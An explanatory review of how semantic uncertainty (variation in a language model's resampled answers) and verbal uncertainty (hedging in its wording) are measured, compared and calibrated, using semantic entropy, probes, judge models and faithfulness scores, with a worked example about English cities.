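# Semantic and verbal uncertainty in large language models: how they diverge and how calibration can be improved

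## What are semantic and verbal uncertainty?

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can show uncertainty in two ways. Semantic uncertainty is how much the meaning of its answers varies when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Verbal uncertainty is how much doubt the wording of a single answer conveys to a reader. The two don't always match, since a model may word each answer confidently even when the answers differ in meaning.

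Suppose a user asks for the 29th largest city in England and the model replies "Bournemouth", without a "maybe" or an "I think". The user then asks the same question ten more times, each in a new conversation. The model answers Bournemouth five times, Norwich three times and Swindon twice. A user who had asked only once would not have known that the answers varied this much. The question and the first reply come from *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025); the counts and the other two cities are invented.

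### Why the same question gets different answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The program divides each score z by the temperature T before the conversion, so that the probability of token i is

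p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

At temperature T = 1, the model samples the next token from its own probabilities. As T approaches 0, it picks the most likely token almost every time. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it involves no randomness.

If the choice of city in the example came down to one token, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ten draws at temperature 1 would look much like the counts above. At temperature 0.1, the probability of Bournemouth would rise above 0.99, and all ten draws would most likely give Bournemouth, although the model itself would be unchanged. Researchers who want to see the spread of answers therefore sample at a fairly high temperature. Ji and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, and one more at 0.1 to stand for the model's most likely answer.

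Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, and a claim can usually be expressed in many ways. If a model is certain that the answer is Bournemouth but spreads its probability evenly over ten phrasings, each full reply gets a probability of only 0.1, which makes the model look very uncertain about the city. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) avoids this problem by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups, called semantic entropy.

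### What each term covers

Semantic uncertainty is how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly. It applies to the question as a whole, while intrinsic confidence applies to a single claim. Researchers usually estimate intrinsic confidence as the share of resampled answers that agree with the claim, which in the example is 0.5 for Bournemouth and 0.3 for Norwich.

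The two quantities usually move together, but they can diverge. Ji and colleagues asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which substance chemists were trying to synthesise when they accidentally discovered the dye mauveine in 1856. At low temperature the model answered "Quinoline", but the resampled answers all gave quinine, which is correct. Semantic uncertainty was therefore zero, even though none of the resampled answers supported the low-temperature answer.

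A model's answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous. "Largest" might mean population or area, and a city's population depends on where one draws its boundary, so a model could name three cities because it is answering three slightly different questions. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, distinguish this kind of uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, and they tried to keep ambiguous questions out of their tests. An ambiguous question calls for wording like "if you mean by population", while a gap in knowledge calls for something like "I'm not sure".

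Verbal uncertainty is the doubt that the wording conveys, whether through a hedge or through a number such as "60% sure". Ji and colleagues define it from the listener's side. Let P be the claim, U the answer and C the context, which here is the question. Then

VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C),

where Pr(P | U, C) is the probability that a listener would give the claim after hearing the answer. If a listener puts the claim about Bournemouth at 0.95 after a flat "Bournemouth", the verbal uncertainty is 0.05. If "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves the same listener at 0.5, it is 0.5. (These values, too, are only for illustration.)

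The formula includes neither the truth of the claim nor anything that happens inside the model. A real listener would also use some knowledge of English cities, but Yona and colleagues exclude this by asking for a judgement based only on the response. Their measure of decisiveness is the probability in the formula before it is subtracted from 1.

### When the two disagree

The mismatch between the uncertainties is the gap between how much doubt the wording conveys and how much the answers vary. Each can be high or low, which gives four cases:

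| | Low verbal uncertainty | High verbal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low semantic uncertainty** (all ten resampled replies name Bournemouth) | "Bournemouth." The wording fits. | "I'm really not sure, maybe Bournemouth." The hedge is unnecessary. |
| **High semantic uncertainty** (the replies split five, three and two) | "Bournemouth." A hedge is missing. | "I'm really not sure, maybe Bournemouth." The wording fits. |

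Semantic and verbal uncertainty were both high when Ji and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 which famous piece the opera *The Tsar Sultan* contains. The model named the composer, Rimsky-Korsakov, but said it could not verify whether the opera had a famous piece. Its doubt was justified, because its ten resampled answers had ten different meanings, one of which was the correct "Flight of the Bumblebee".

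The combination of low semantic and high verbal uncertainty is less clear-cut than the table suggests. When asked which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding, the same model replied all ten times, in varying words, that it had no information. Those replies all mean the same thing, so the measured semantic uncertainty is zero, even though they express as much doubt as possible. Ji and colleagues treat this as an artefact of the measure rather than a fault in the model's behaviour, which seems right. Any count of mismatches needs to separate a consistent "I don't know" from a needless hedge on an answer that never changes.

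The bottom left cell worries people most, because the model words a guess as a fact. Ji and colleagues connect it with hallucinations, the usual name for false statements that a model makes up. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, go further and propose reserving the word for errors that a model states without qualification. Under their definition, "maybe Bournemouth" is a hypothesis even if it is wrong. Many papers still count any false answer as a hallucination, so hallucination rates from different papers may not measure the same thing.

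### Faithful and factual calibration

A mismatch between a model's wording and its resampled answers is also different from a factual error. Factual calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives 90% confidence to each answer in a set, about 90% of those answers are correct. Faithful calibration, a term from *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), compares the confidence a model expresses with its intrinsic confidence, so it can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

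Faithfulness and correctness can each occur without the other. When Ji and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 what a third divided by a half is, it answered 6 instead of two-thirds. The resampled answers were wrong in the same way, mostly from dividing 3 by 0.5, and their semantic entropy was zero. An assured tone is faithful here because the model would give the same answer if asked again. A model that consistently made this sort of mistake on every question, and always sounded sure, would be perfectly faithful but never right. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes", and only more or better knowledge removes them.

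In the reverse case, a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy but not its intrinsic confidence. Suppose a model attaches "I'm about 60% sure" to every reply and is right 60% of the time, so its factual calibration is perfect. On half of the questions, all ten resampled answers agree with the reply, and on the other half only two do. The intrinsic confidence is then 1.0 on the first half and 0.2 on the second, so the stated 60% is off by 0.4 every time.

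Research on the problem began with the accuracy of models' answers. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) found that when Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot answered trivia questions confidently, only 14% of its answers were correct. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had Anthropic's models estimate the probability that their own answers were true.

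Yona and colleagues gave two reasons in 2024 for using a standard other than factual calibration. First, factual calibration requires a model to tell its true answers from its false ones, and models are worst at this where a warning would matter most. A model that cannot do this at all can meet the requirement only by hedging every answer equally, which is useless to the reader. Second, they gave a thought experiment in which a model that has learned from conspiracy channels may give the same false answer every time. To be factually calibrated, it would have to say "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which misrepresents how certain it is.

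The reader wants to know about English cities and has little interest in the state of the model. Wording that faithfully reflects the model's intrinsic confidence helps this reader only to the extent that the confidence tracks the truth. Two standard measures help to judge how closely it does.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into K groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps:

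ECE = (1/K) Σ |accuracy(k) − confidence(k)|, with the sum running over the groups k.

Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of answers. When groups differ in size, researchers usually weight each one by its number of answers. Lower scores are better, and the model that always claims 60% gets the best possible score, zero.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, for instance a correct answer above an incorrect one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. The model that always claims 60% has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every answer the same score. A model can therefore have a good ECE even if its confidence scores don't help distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

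In Yona, Geva and Matias's survey of published results, the AUROC of models' confidence signals on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong a quarter of the time. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of its correct ones. Intrinsic confidence is therefore informative about truth, but much less than one would like, and a model that expresses its confidence faithfully will still state some falsehoods with full assurance.

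The two goals can also conflict. Liu and colleagues report that existing methods for improving factual calibration can make faithful calibration worse.

### Base models, tuned models and their activations

Most assistants begin as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then tune the model to follow instructions, partly on example dialogues and often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A model's name often shows whether it has been tuned. For example, Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is its instruction-tuned version.

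Results for base models may not hold for RLHF models, and vice versa. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are remarkably well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, even though they are trained only on tokens. For such a model, an answer with five-in-ten support, like Bournemouth, would be right about half the time. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked miscalibrated at first, but that a simple temperature adjustment corrected much of this on several tests. This finding is about probabilities and leaves open how either kind of model expresses uncertainty in words.

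Some researchers study a network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each token. They train a probe, a simple and usually linear model, to estimate some quantity from those numbers. Ji and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last token of the question, which let them estimate both semantic and verbal uncertainty before the model had generated any of its answer. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to produce "Bournemouth" rather than "maybe Bournemouth". To test that, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the wording changes too.

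## How is a model's uncertainty about meaning measured?

A standard measure is semantic entropy, the entropy of sampled answers after a program has grouped them by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* tested it in 2023 on OPT, a family of base models. In 2024, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues revised the calculation and applied it to chat models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

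### From sampled answers to an entropy

Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers per question at temperature 1. At each step, they let the model choose only from the 50 most likely tokens, and only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Excluding less likely tokens can hide some uncertainty. For example, if a single token determined the city and Bournemouth had a probability of 0.92, the set would contain only Bournemouth, and no other city could appear among the ten answers.

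The program then determines which answers mean the same thing. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other. "Bournemouth, in Dorset" entails "Bournemouth", but the short answer doesn't entail the long one, because it leaves out the county. The program attaches the question to both answers before comparing them, since the word "Bournemouth" isn't a claim on its own.

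*Semantic Uncertainty* used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Checked against 300 hand-labelled answers, it was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 with a short prompt because its judgements agreed well with human raters' judgements.

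The program clusters the answers one at a time. It compares each answer with the first member of every existing cluster and adds it to a cluster if the two answers entail each other. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons. In the example from the previous section, this gives three clusters: five answers for Bournemouth, three for Norwich and two for Swindon.

The simpler way to give each cluster a probability is to count. Farquhar and colleagues call the result discrete semantic entropy. If p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c, then

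SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), with the sum running over the clusters c.

For the three cities this is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03.

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses the natural logarithm. Ten answers that all named Bournemouth would give an entropy of 0. Three equally common cities would give ln 3, or 1.10, so the example is close to the maximum for three meanings. Ten different cities would give ln 10, or 2.30.

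The other version uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often replace it with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They add these values within each cluster and divide by the total over all clusters. *Semantic Uncertainty* illustrates the effect of adding with an invented example, in which a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94, but it falls to 0.33 when the first two are merged into one meaning with a probability of 0.9.

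The entropy depends on whether the sum includes every sampled answer or each distinct wording only once. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) includes every sampled answer. If each city is a single token with the probability from the example, Bournemouth gets 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, Norwich 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and Swindon 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The shares become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the entropy drops to 0.85. Likely answers gain weight twice, because the model draws them more often and each draw also counts for more. With each wording included once, the shares return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy to 1.03.

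The last step has also changed. The 2023 formula averages −ln p(c) over the clusters with equal weight, whereas Farquhar and colleagues weight each cluster by its probability, as in the formula above. For the three cities, the 2023 formula gives 1.17, which is above the maximum entropy for three meanings, because it gives Swindon the same weight as Bournemouth. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the older formula, with five samples per question, so entropy values from different papers may not be comparable.

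Researchers test these measures by how well they predict errors, because a model's uncertainty can't be read directly. Farquhar and colleagues did this for 30 combinations of question sets and chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, a method from Kadavath and colleagues, gave 0.698. The counting version of semantic entropy did about as well as the version with probabilities, and it can be used on commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden.

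The number of clusters alone helps predict whether a model's answer is correct. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, OPT's 30-billion-parameter model answered each TriviaQA question ten times. Its ten answers had an average of 1.89 different meanings for questions it got right and 3.89 for questions it got wrong. Predicting correctness from the number of meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

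### Confidence in a single claim

The entropy of 1.03 describes the question as a whole. It isn't a probability, so it can't be subtracted from a stated "60% sure". Zhang and colleagues therefore test only whether semantic entropy falls as stated confidence rises, not how far apart the two are.

Intrinsic confidence starts from the claim instead. The model answers the question K more times, and a judge, usually another language model, marks each new answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral. Suppose support scores 1, contradiction 0 and neutrality 0.5. The confidence is then the average:

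confidence(claim) = (1/K) Σ score(k), with the sum running over the K resampled answers.

For "Bournemouth", five answers support the claim and five contradict it, so its score is 0.5. The three cities have different scores but share one entropy. The same score can also occur with different entropies. If the other five answers had all named Norwich, Bournemouth would still score 0.5, but the entropy would be 0.69. If they had named five different cities, the entropy would be 1.50. Deciding whether "Bournemouth" needs a "maybe" requires the claim's score. Entropy is better suited to deciding whether the model should attempt the question at all.

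The score also depends on how neutral answers are counted. If the two Swindon answers had been "I don't know", Bournemouth would get 0.6 under the scoring above, 0.5 if only supporting answers counted, and 0.7 if every answer that didn't contradict it counted. When a model often declines to answer, this choice can change the result as much as a real change in the model would.

Neutrality is more common with long replies. If the model had added that Bournemouth lies on the south coast, the answers naming Norwich would neither support nor contradict the addition, and its score would move towards the middle even if the model always places Bournemouth on the coast. Farquhar and colleagues had a similar problem when GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people. Regenerated sentences might cover a person's family one time and profession the next, so the variation revealed little about any particular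 fact.

A language model split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of which were false, and wrote six questions for each claim that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times. The method computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions. This measure, discrete semantic entropy, detected the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were likely to be true. Most of the errors in the procedure came from the questions, some of which didn't address the main point of the claim.

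A small number of samples also limits precision. If a model names Bournemouth half the time, its share in ten answers has a standard error of 0.16, so shares of 0.4 and 0.6 are both common. Even when all ten answers agree, the model may still be uncertain. If it names Bournemouth 90% of the time, all ten answers will name it in about 35% of trials (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

### Predicting the entropy in a single pass

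Sampling five to ten answers to a question takes five to ten times as much compute as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model. For each training question, they saved the activations from one answer, sampled ten further answers at temperature 1 and computed their discrete semantic entropy. They then split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, choosing the threshold that made the entropies within each group as similar as possible. Each probe learned to predict the group from the activations. It outputs the probability that the entropy is high, so it doesn't directly distinguish an entropy of 1.0 nats from one of 1.5.

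Probes on the activations near the end of a short answer distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the questions and the model (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral 7B or Phi-3 Mini). Probes on the last token of the question did only slightly worse. They need even less compute, since a system could decline a question before generating any of the answer.

Some of the highest scores are suspect because a probe can earn them by recognising the type of question. Probes on Llama-2-7B, even on its early layers, scored very well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Many of these questions call for a yes or no, which leaves little room for different meanings. Kossen and colleagues ran a better test on TriviaQA by giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50.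 The probe's estimates also fell, although its training questions had no passages.

The probes detected wrong answers less reliably than sampling did, but on unfamiliar kinds of question they did better than probes trained to predict correctness directly. They still need sampled answers for training, but they don't need an answer key.

### When agreement misleads

All of these measures depend on variation, so they miss errors that don't vary. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. But a misconception from the training data can come back every time, like Llama 3.1's answer of 6 for a third divided by a half, with an entropy of 0 and an intrinsic confidence of 1. Taking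 more samples doesn't help, because they repeat the error. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, Farquhar said that the method would not catch consistent mistakes.

Consistent refusals look just as certain, as with Llama 3.1's ten replies about Blue String Pudding. Farquhar and colleagues found this problem in GPT-4's biographies and manually set the uncertainty to its maximum when more than half of the answers to a question contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". The rule is sensible, but it depends on a list of phrases and would miss a refusal such as "I can't verify that". It also changes what the number means, because a high value may now come from ten identical refusals.

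Extra detail causes the opposite problem. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate clusters and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Entropy over wordings would have classified this case correctly. Scoring the claim "1998" also avoids the problem, because it only requires checking whether each answer supports the claim, and the full date does.

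For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the rule, counting two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This merges "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it would also merge "1998" with "3 March 1998", and the two full dates contradict each other. The grouping can then depend on the order in which the program processes the answers. No entailment test can determine how much detail should count as a different meaning, because that depends on what the person asking wants to know.

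### How temperature changes the result

The measured uncertainty also depends on the sampling temperature. If one token determines the city, the entropy is 1.03 at temperature 1, 0.85 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.1.

*Semantic Uncertainty* found that a temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC for OPT on TriviaQA. Higher temperatures produced more varied answers and lower ones more accurate answers, and 0.5 balanced the two. Farquhar and colleagues used temperature 1 and reported that the method wasn't particularly sensitive to how they sampled. This may be partly because their cut-off for unlikely tokens removes some of the rare answers that a lower temperature would also suppress.

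Lamb and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the statistics and machine learning conference AISTATS in 2026, found a larger effect. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, and at a temperature fitted to questions with known answers. The fitting adjusts one number, broadly so as to make the known answers more probable. They then drew ten answers to each test question and took the final answer from the cluster with the most confidence. For Qwen, the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy was as follows:

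| Questions | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| SQuAD (questions about a given passage) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

On the first two sets, most of the gain comes from lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, and fitting it adds about two more points. On SQuAD, fitting adds eleven points. But when Lamb and colleagues took the final answer from greedy decoding, two of the four kinds of entropy they report for Natural Questions did slightly better at 0.5 than at the fitted temperature.

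Fitting also improved factual calibration, mainly on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the models had been poorly calibrated. A more elaborate method that chooses a separate temperature for each token did worse overall. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to filler words, which such a method can learn to predict well without capturing the meaning any better. When they varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for Llama on Natural Questions, calibration improved up to about ten samples and then levelled off, while the AUROC hardly changed.

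A fitted temperature is a good choice for predicting errors, but it makes less sense as a standard for faithful calibration. If someone uses an assistant at temperature 1 and the fitted temperature is 0.5, the measured spread of answers is narrower than the spread they would see by asking again, so a hedge that matches their experience might look unnecessary. Studies of faithfulness should therefore sample at the temperature people use, or at least report how much the result changes with temperature.

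### When the shares match accuracy

A share of 0.5 for Bournemouth describes how the model answers. How well it estimates the chance that Bournemouth is correct depends on how developers trained the model and how the model reaches its answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers an explanation of when the share and the chance should match.

The argument starts from the loss, which training tries to minimise. Suppose that on some set of questions a model's most common meaning has a share of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its loss by moving some probability away from the most common meaning whenever the share is 70%. If that adjustment is easy to learn, ordinary training should already have made it. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. It assumes that training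 finds all the easy adjustments, and has only partial theoretical support for this assumption.

The adjustment has to begin with the first token, because that token already makes some answers more likely than others. The model must therefore be able to anticipate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, though it doesn't need to know which answer is correct. Base models should thus be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this calibration, since it optimises something other than text prediction. Reasoning step by step should also weaken calibration, because a model that has to work out an answer can't anticipate it from the question alone.

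More than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, largely support this. Each model answered every question 50 times at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Among base models that answered directly, the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident, so answers with a 70% share tended to be right less than 70% of the time.

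Calibration depends on the kind of tuning. One study compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one tuned on example dialogues, and one then trained further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The third was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory allows for this result because training on example dialogues still rewards predicting text.

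Reasoning changed the direction of the error. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always correct, but often had only a modest lead over the others. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on competition problems. An answer with a share of 0.5 from a reasoning model could therefore be correct much more or much less than half the time, and one would have to test the model on similar questions to find out which.

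It may be possible to estimate a base model's calibration without an answer key. In the paper, small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models were trained to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. Where the add-on's prediction was close to the real distribution, the model was usually well calibrated.

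## How is expressed uncertainty scored and compared with the internal kind?

Intrinsic confidence is a number between 0 and 1, so to compare it with a phrase like "maybe Bournemouth", researchers have to turn the phrase into a number too. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, search its answer for hedges, or have a second model rate how certain the answer sounds.

### Turning words into numbers

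The simplest method is to prompt the model to add a numerical confidence to its answer, for example from 0 to 100, which a program then extracts. However, this number doesn't measure how the model expresses uncertainty in the wording of its ordinary answers. A model may always answer "Bournemouth" without hedging and give "60%" only when asked for a number.

A list of hedge words works on ordinary answers, though a plain word search can mistake "without a doubt" for a hedge because it contains "doubt". Yona and colleagues note that earlier work, including that of Mielke and colleagues, recorded only whether a claim was hedged. This puts "almost certainly Bournemouth" and "there's a slim chance it's Bournemouth" in the same class.

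In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), Liu and Cohan used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to find the hedges. They checked 300 samples by hand and found that 97% of the hedges it reported were real and that it missed none. They then estimated what each hedge means for the model being tested by averaging that model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences in which it used the phrase. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, "I think" gets 0.7. This shows whether a model uses a phrase consistently, which is a weaker requirement than using it as people do. A model that wrote "perhaps" only at a confidence of 0.9 would pass, although it would mislead readers.

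Most studies of faithful calibration have a judge model read the answer and score its decisiveness from 0 to 1. Yona and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini Ultra with worked examples to extract the claim and score it in one step. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to split a reply into claims and then score each one. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) gives each step of a model's written reasoning a single score, because its focus is the reasoning more than the facts mentioned in it.

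*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared three measures of confidence in 80 models: a number the models were asked to give, a judge's score of their hedging, and token probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, the judge's scores generally had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC. But a single prompt asked for both the number and the hedged wording, so the result doesn't show how models hedge unprompted. The AUROC of some small models was also misleading. These models often failed to follow the instructions or gave no sign of uncertainty, and the judge tended to score such outputs as uncertain. Many of these outputs were wrong, so the scores separated right from wrong answers for a reason that had little to do with hedging.

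Judges also differ in how they score replies that avoid the question. Gani and colleagues use a prompt that instructs the judge to give such replies the maximum decisiveness score, and one of its examples gives "not enough information" a 1.0. This makes sense if that is a permitted answer, as in some fact-checking tasks, but it would also score Llama 3.1's replies about Blue String Pudding as completely certain.

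Yona et al. and Liu et al. exclude from their scores any questions that the model doesn't answer. In Yona et al.'s tests, models left about 1% of questions unanswered under a plain prompt and about 10% when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. The scores for the two prompts therefore cover somewhat different questions, and the excluded questions may well be the ones the models were least certain about.

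### Checking the judge against people

Decisiveness is meant to reflect how a listener would interpret the words, so researchers compare the judge's scores with human ratings. For short answers, they use a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider in which people assigned probabilities to phrases such as "highly likely". Yona and colleagues rewrote 100 model answers to include phrases from the survey and found that Gemini Ultra's average score for each phrase generally agreed with the human range. They also found that, for 100 examples, intrinsic confidence based on the judge's decisions correlated at 0.97 with that based on their own labels.

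Liu and colleagues repeated the test of decisiveness with 300 answers and got a much worse result for the earlier scoring setup. They tried seven judge models with several prompts and kept the best combination. They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only their order. Gani and colleagues later ran a similar check on a newer judge:

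| Scoring setup, short answers | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues' setup, as tested by Liu and colleagues | 0.210 | 0.063 |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.665 | 0.643 |
| Gani and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.884 | 0.869 |

A Spearman correlation of 0.063 means that the old setup's ranking of the phrases barely matched the human ranking, which casts some doubt on the fine detail of the 2024 results. Their main finding is safer, because an answer without any hedge is easy to recognise.

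The newer figures also need some caution. Liu and colleagues chose their judge and prompt using the same correlations they report, so 0.665 may be slightly too high. Gani and colleagues generated their own test answers, so part of the rise to 0.884 could come from easier material. In both studies, people rated the phrase rather than the rewritten sentence. On 800 longer texts that people rated as a whole, Liu and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.680 and a Spearman correlation of 0.663. Gani and colleagues describe their newer judge as competitive with those results, not clearly better.

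Scoring a hedging phrase without the rest of its sentence can give the wrong result. One worked example in Gani and colleagues' prompt says there is "little chance that anyone other than" José María Arguedas directed a certain film. This implies that Arguedas almost certainly directed it, but the example has a score of 0.129, which fits the words "little chance" and not the whole sentence. The prompt also describes "likely" as more assertive than "probable", yet its example with "probably" has a score of 0.689 and its example with "likely" has 0.267. These two scores seem to come from different kinds of human rating, one of probability words and one of how assertive a whole text sounds, so the examples give the judge a slightly inconsistent standard.

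### The faithfulness score

Once a claim has a decisiveness and an intrinsic confidence, the natural measure of the gap is the difference between them. Yona and colleagues take the absolute difference for each claim, average it over the reply and subtract the result from 1:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness(n) − confidence(n)|, with the sum running over the N claims in the reply.

A score of 1 means that the decisiveness of every claim equals the model's intrinsic confidence in it. In the running example, "Bournemouth" has an intrinsic confidence of 0.5. If the judge gives the unhedged answer a decisiveness of 1, its faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. If the judge gives "maybe Bournemouth" a decisiveness of 0.55, the faithfulness is 1 − |0.55 − 0.5| = 0.95.

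Because faithfulness uses an absolute value, a missing hedge lowers it just as an unnecessary one does. If all ten answers had named Bournemouth, a hedge with a decisiveness of 0.5 would also have scored 0.5. Average faithfulness therefore doesn't show whether a model sounds too sure or too doubtful, so a reader also has to look at average decisiveness and average confidence.

Adding safe facts to a reply can raise its score. For example, the model might answer "Bournemouth, which is on the south coast", without a hedge, and every resampled answer might agree about the coast. The claim about the city has a gap of 0.5 and the claim about the coast has none, so the reply scores 0.75, even though the model is just as overconfident about the city as before.

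The score also depends on how researchers obtain the further answers. Liu and colleagues compare each claim with 20 further responses that they generate by beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each step instead of drawing them at random. Beam search typically returns each distinct text only once, however probable it is. If "Bournemouth" had a probability of 0.9 and nineteen replies naming other cities shared the rest, only one of the 20 responses would support Bournemouth, although a user who asked again would see it about 90% of the time. Confidence measured this way can therefore differ from the share of resampled answers that the definition describes.

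### Averaging over levels of confidence

A whole model can be scored by its average faithfulness over many questions, which Yona and colleagues call mean faithful generation (MFG). This score favors confident models, because the MFG of a model that never hedges equals its average intrinsic confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, the most confident models in the 2024 tests had an average intrinsic confidence of about 0.8, so they could score about that much without expressing any doubt.

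Conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, removes this advantage by giving every level of confidence the same weight. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width and sorts the replies into them by intrinsic confidence. It averages the faithfulness within each bin and then averages the ten results:

cMFG = (1/10) Σ f(j), where f(j) is the average faithfulness of the replies in bin j.

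Suppose a model gives 100 answers without hedging, 90 with an intrinsic confidence of 1 and 10 with a confidence of 0.2. Its MFG is 0.92. Averaging the two occupied confidence bins instead gives (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, because the ten doubtful answers now count as much as the other ninety. Binning is meant to have this effect, but it also makes the score depend heavily on a few answers.
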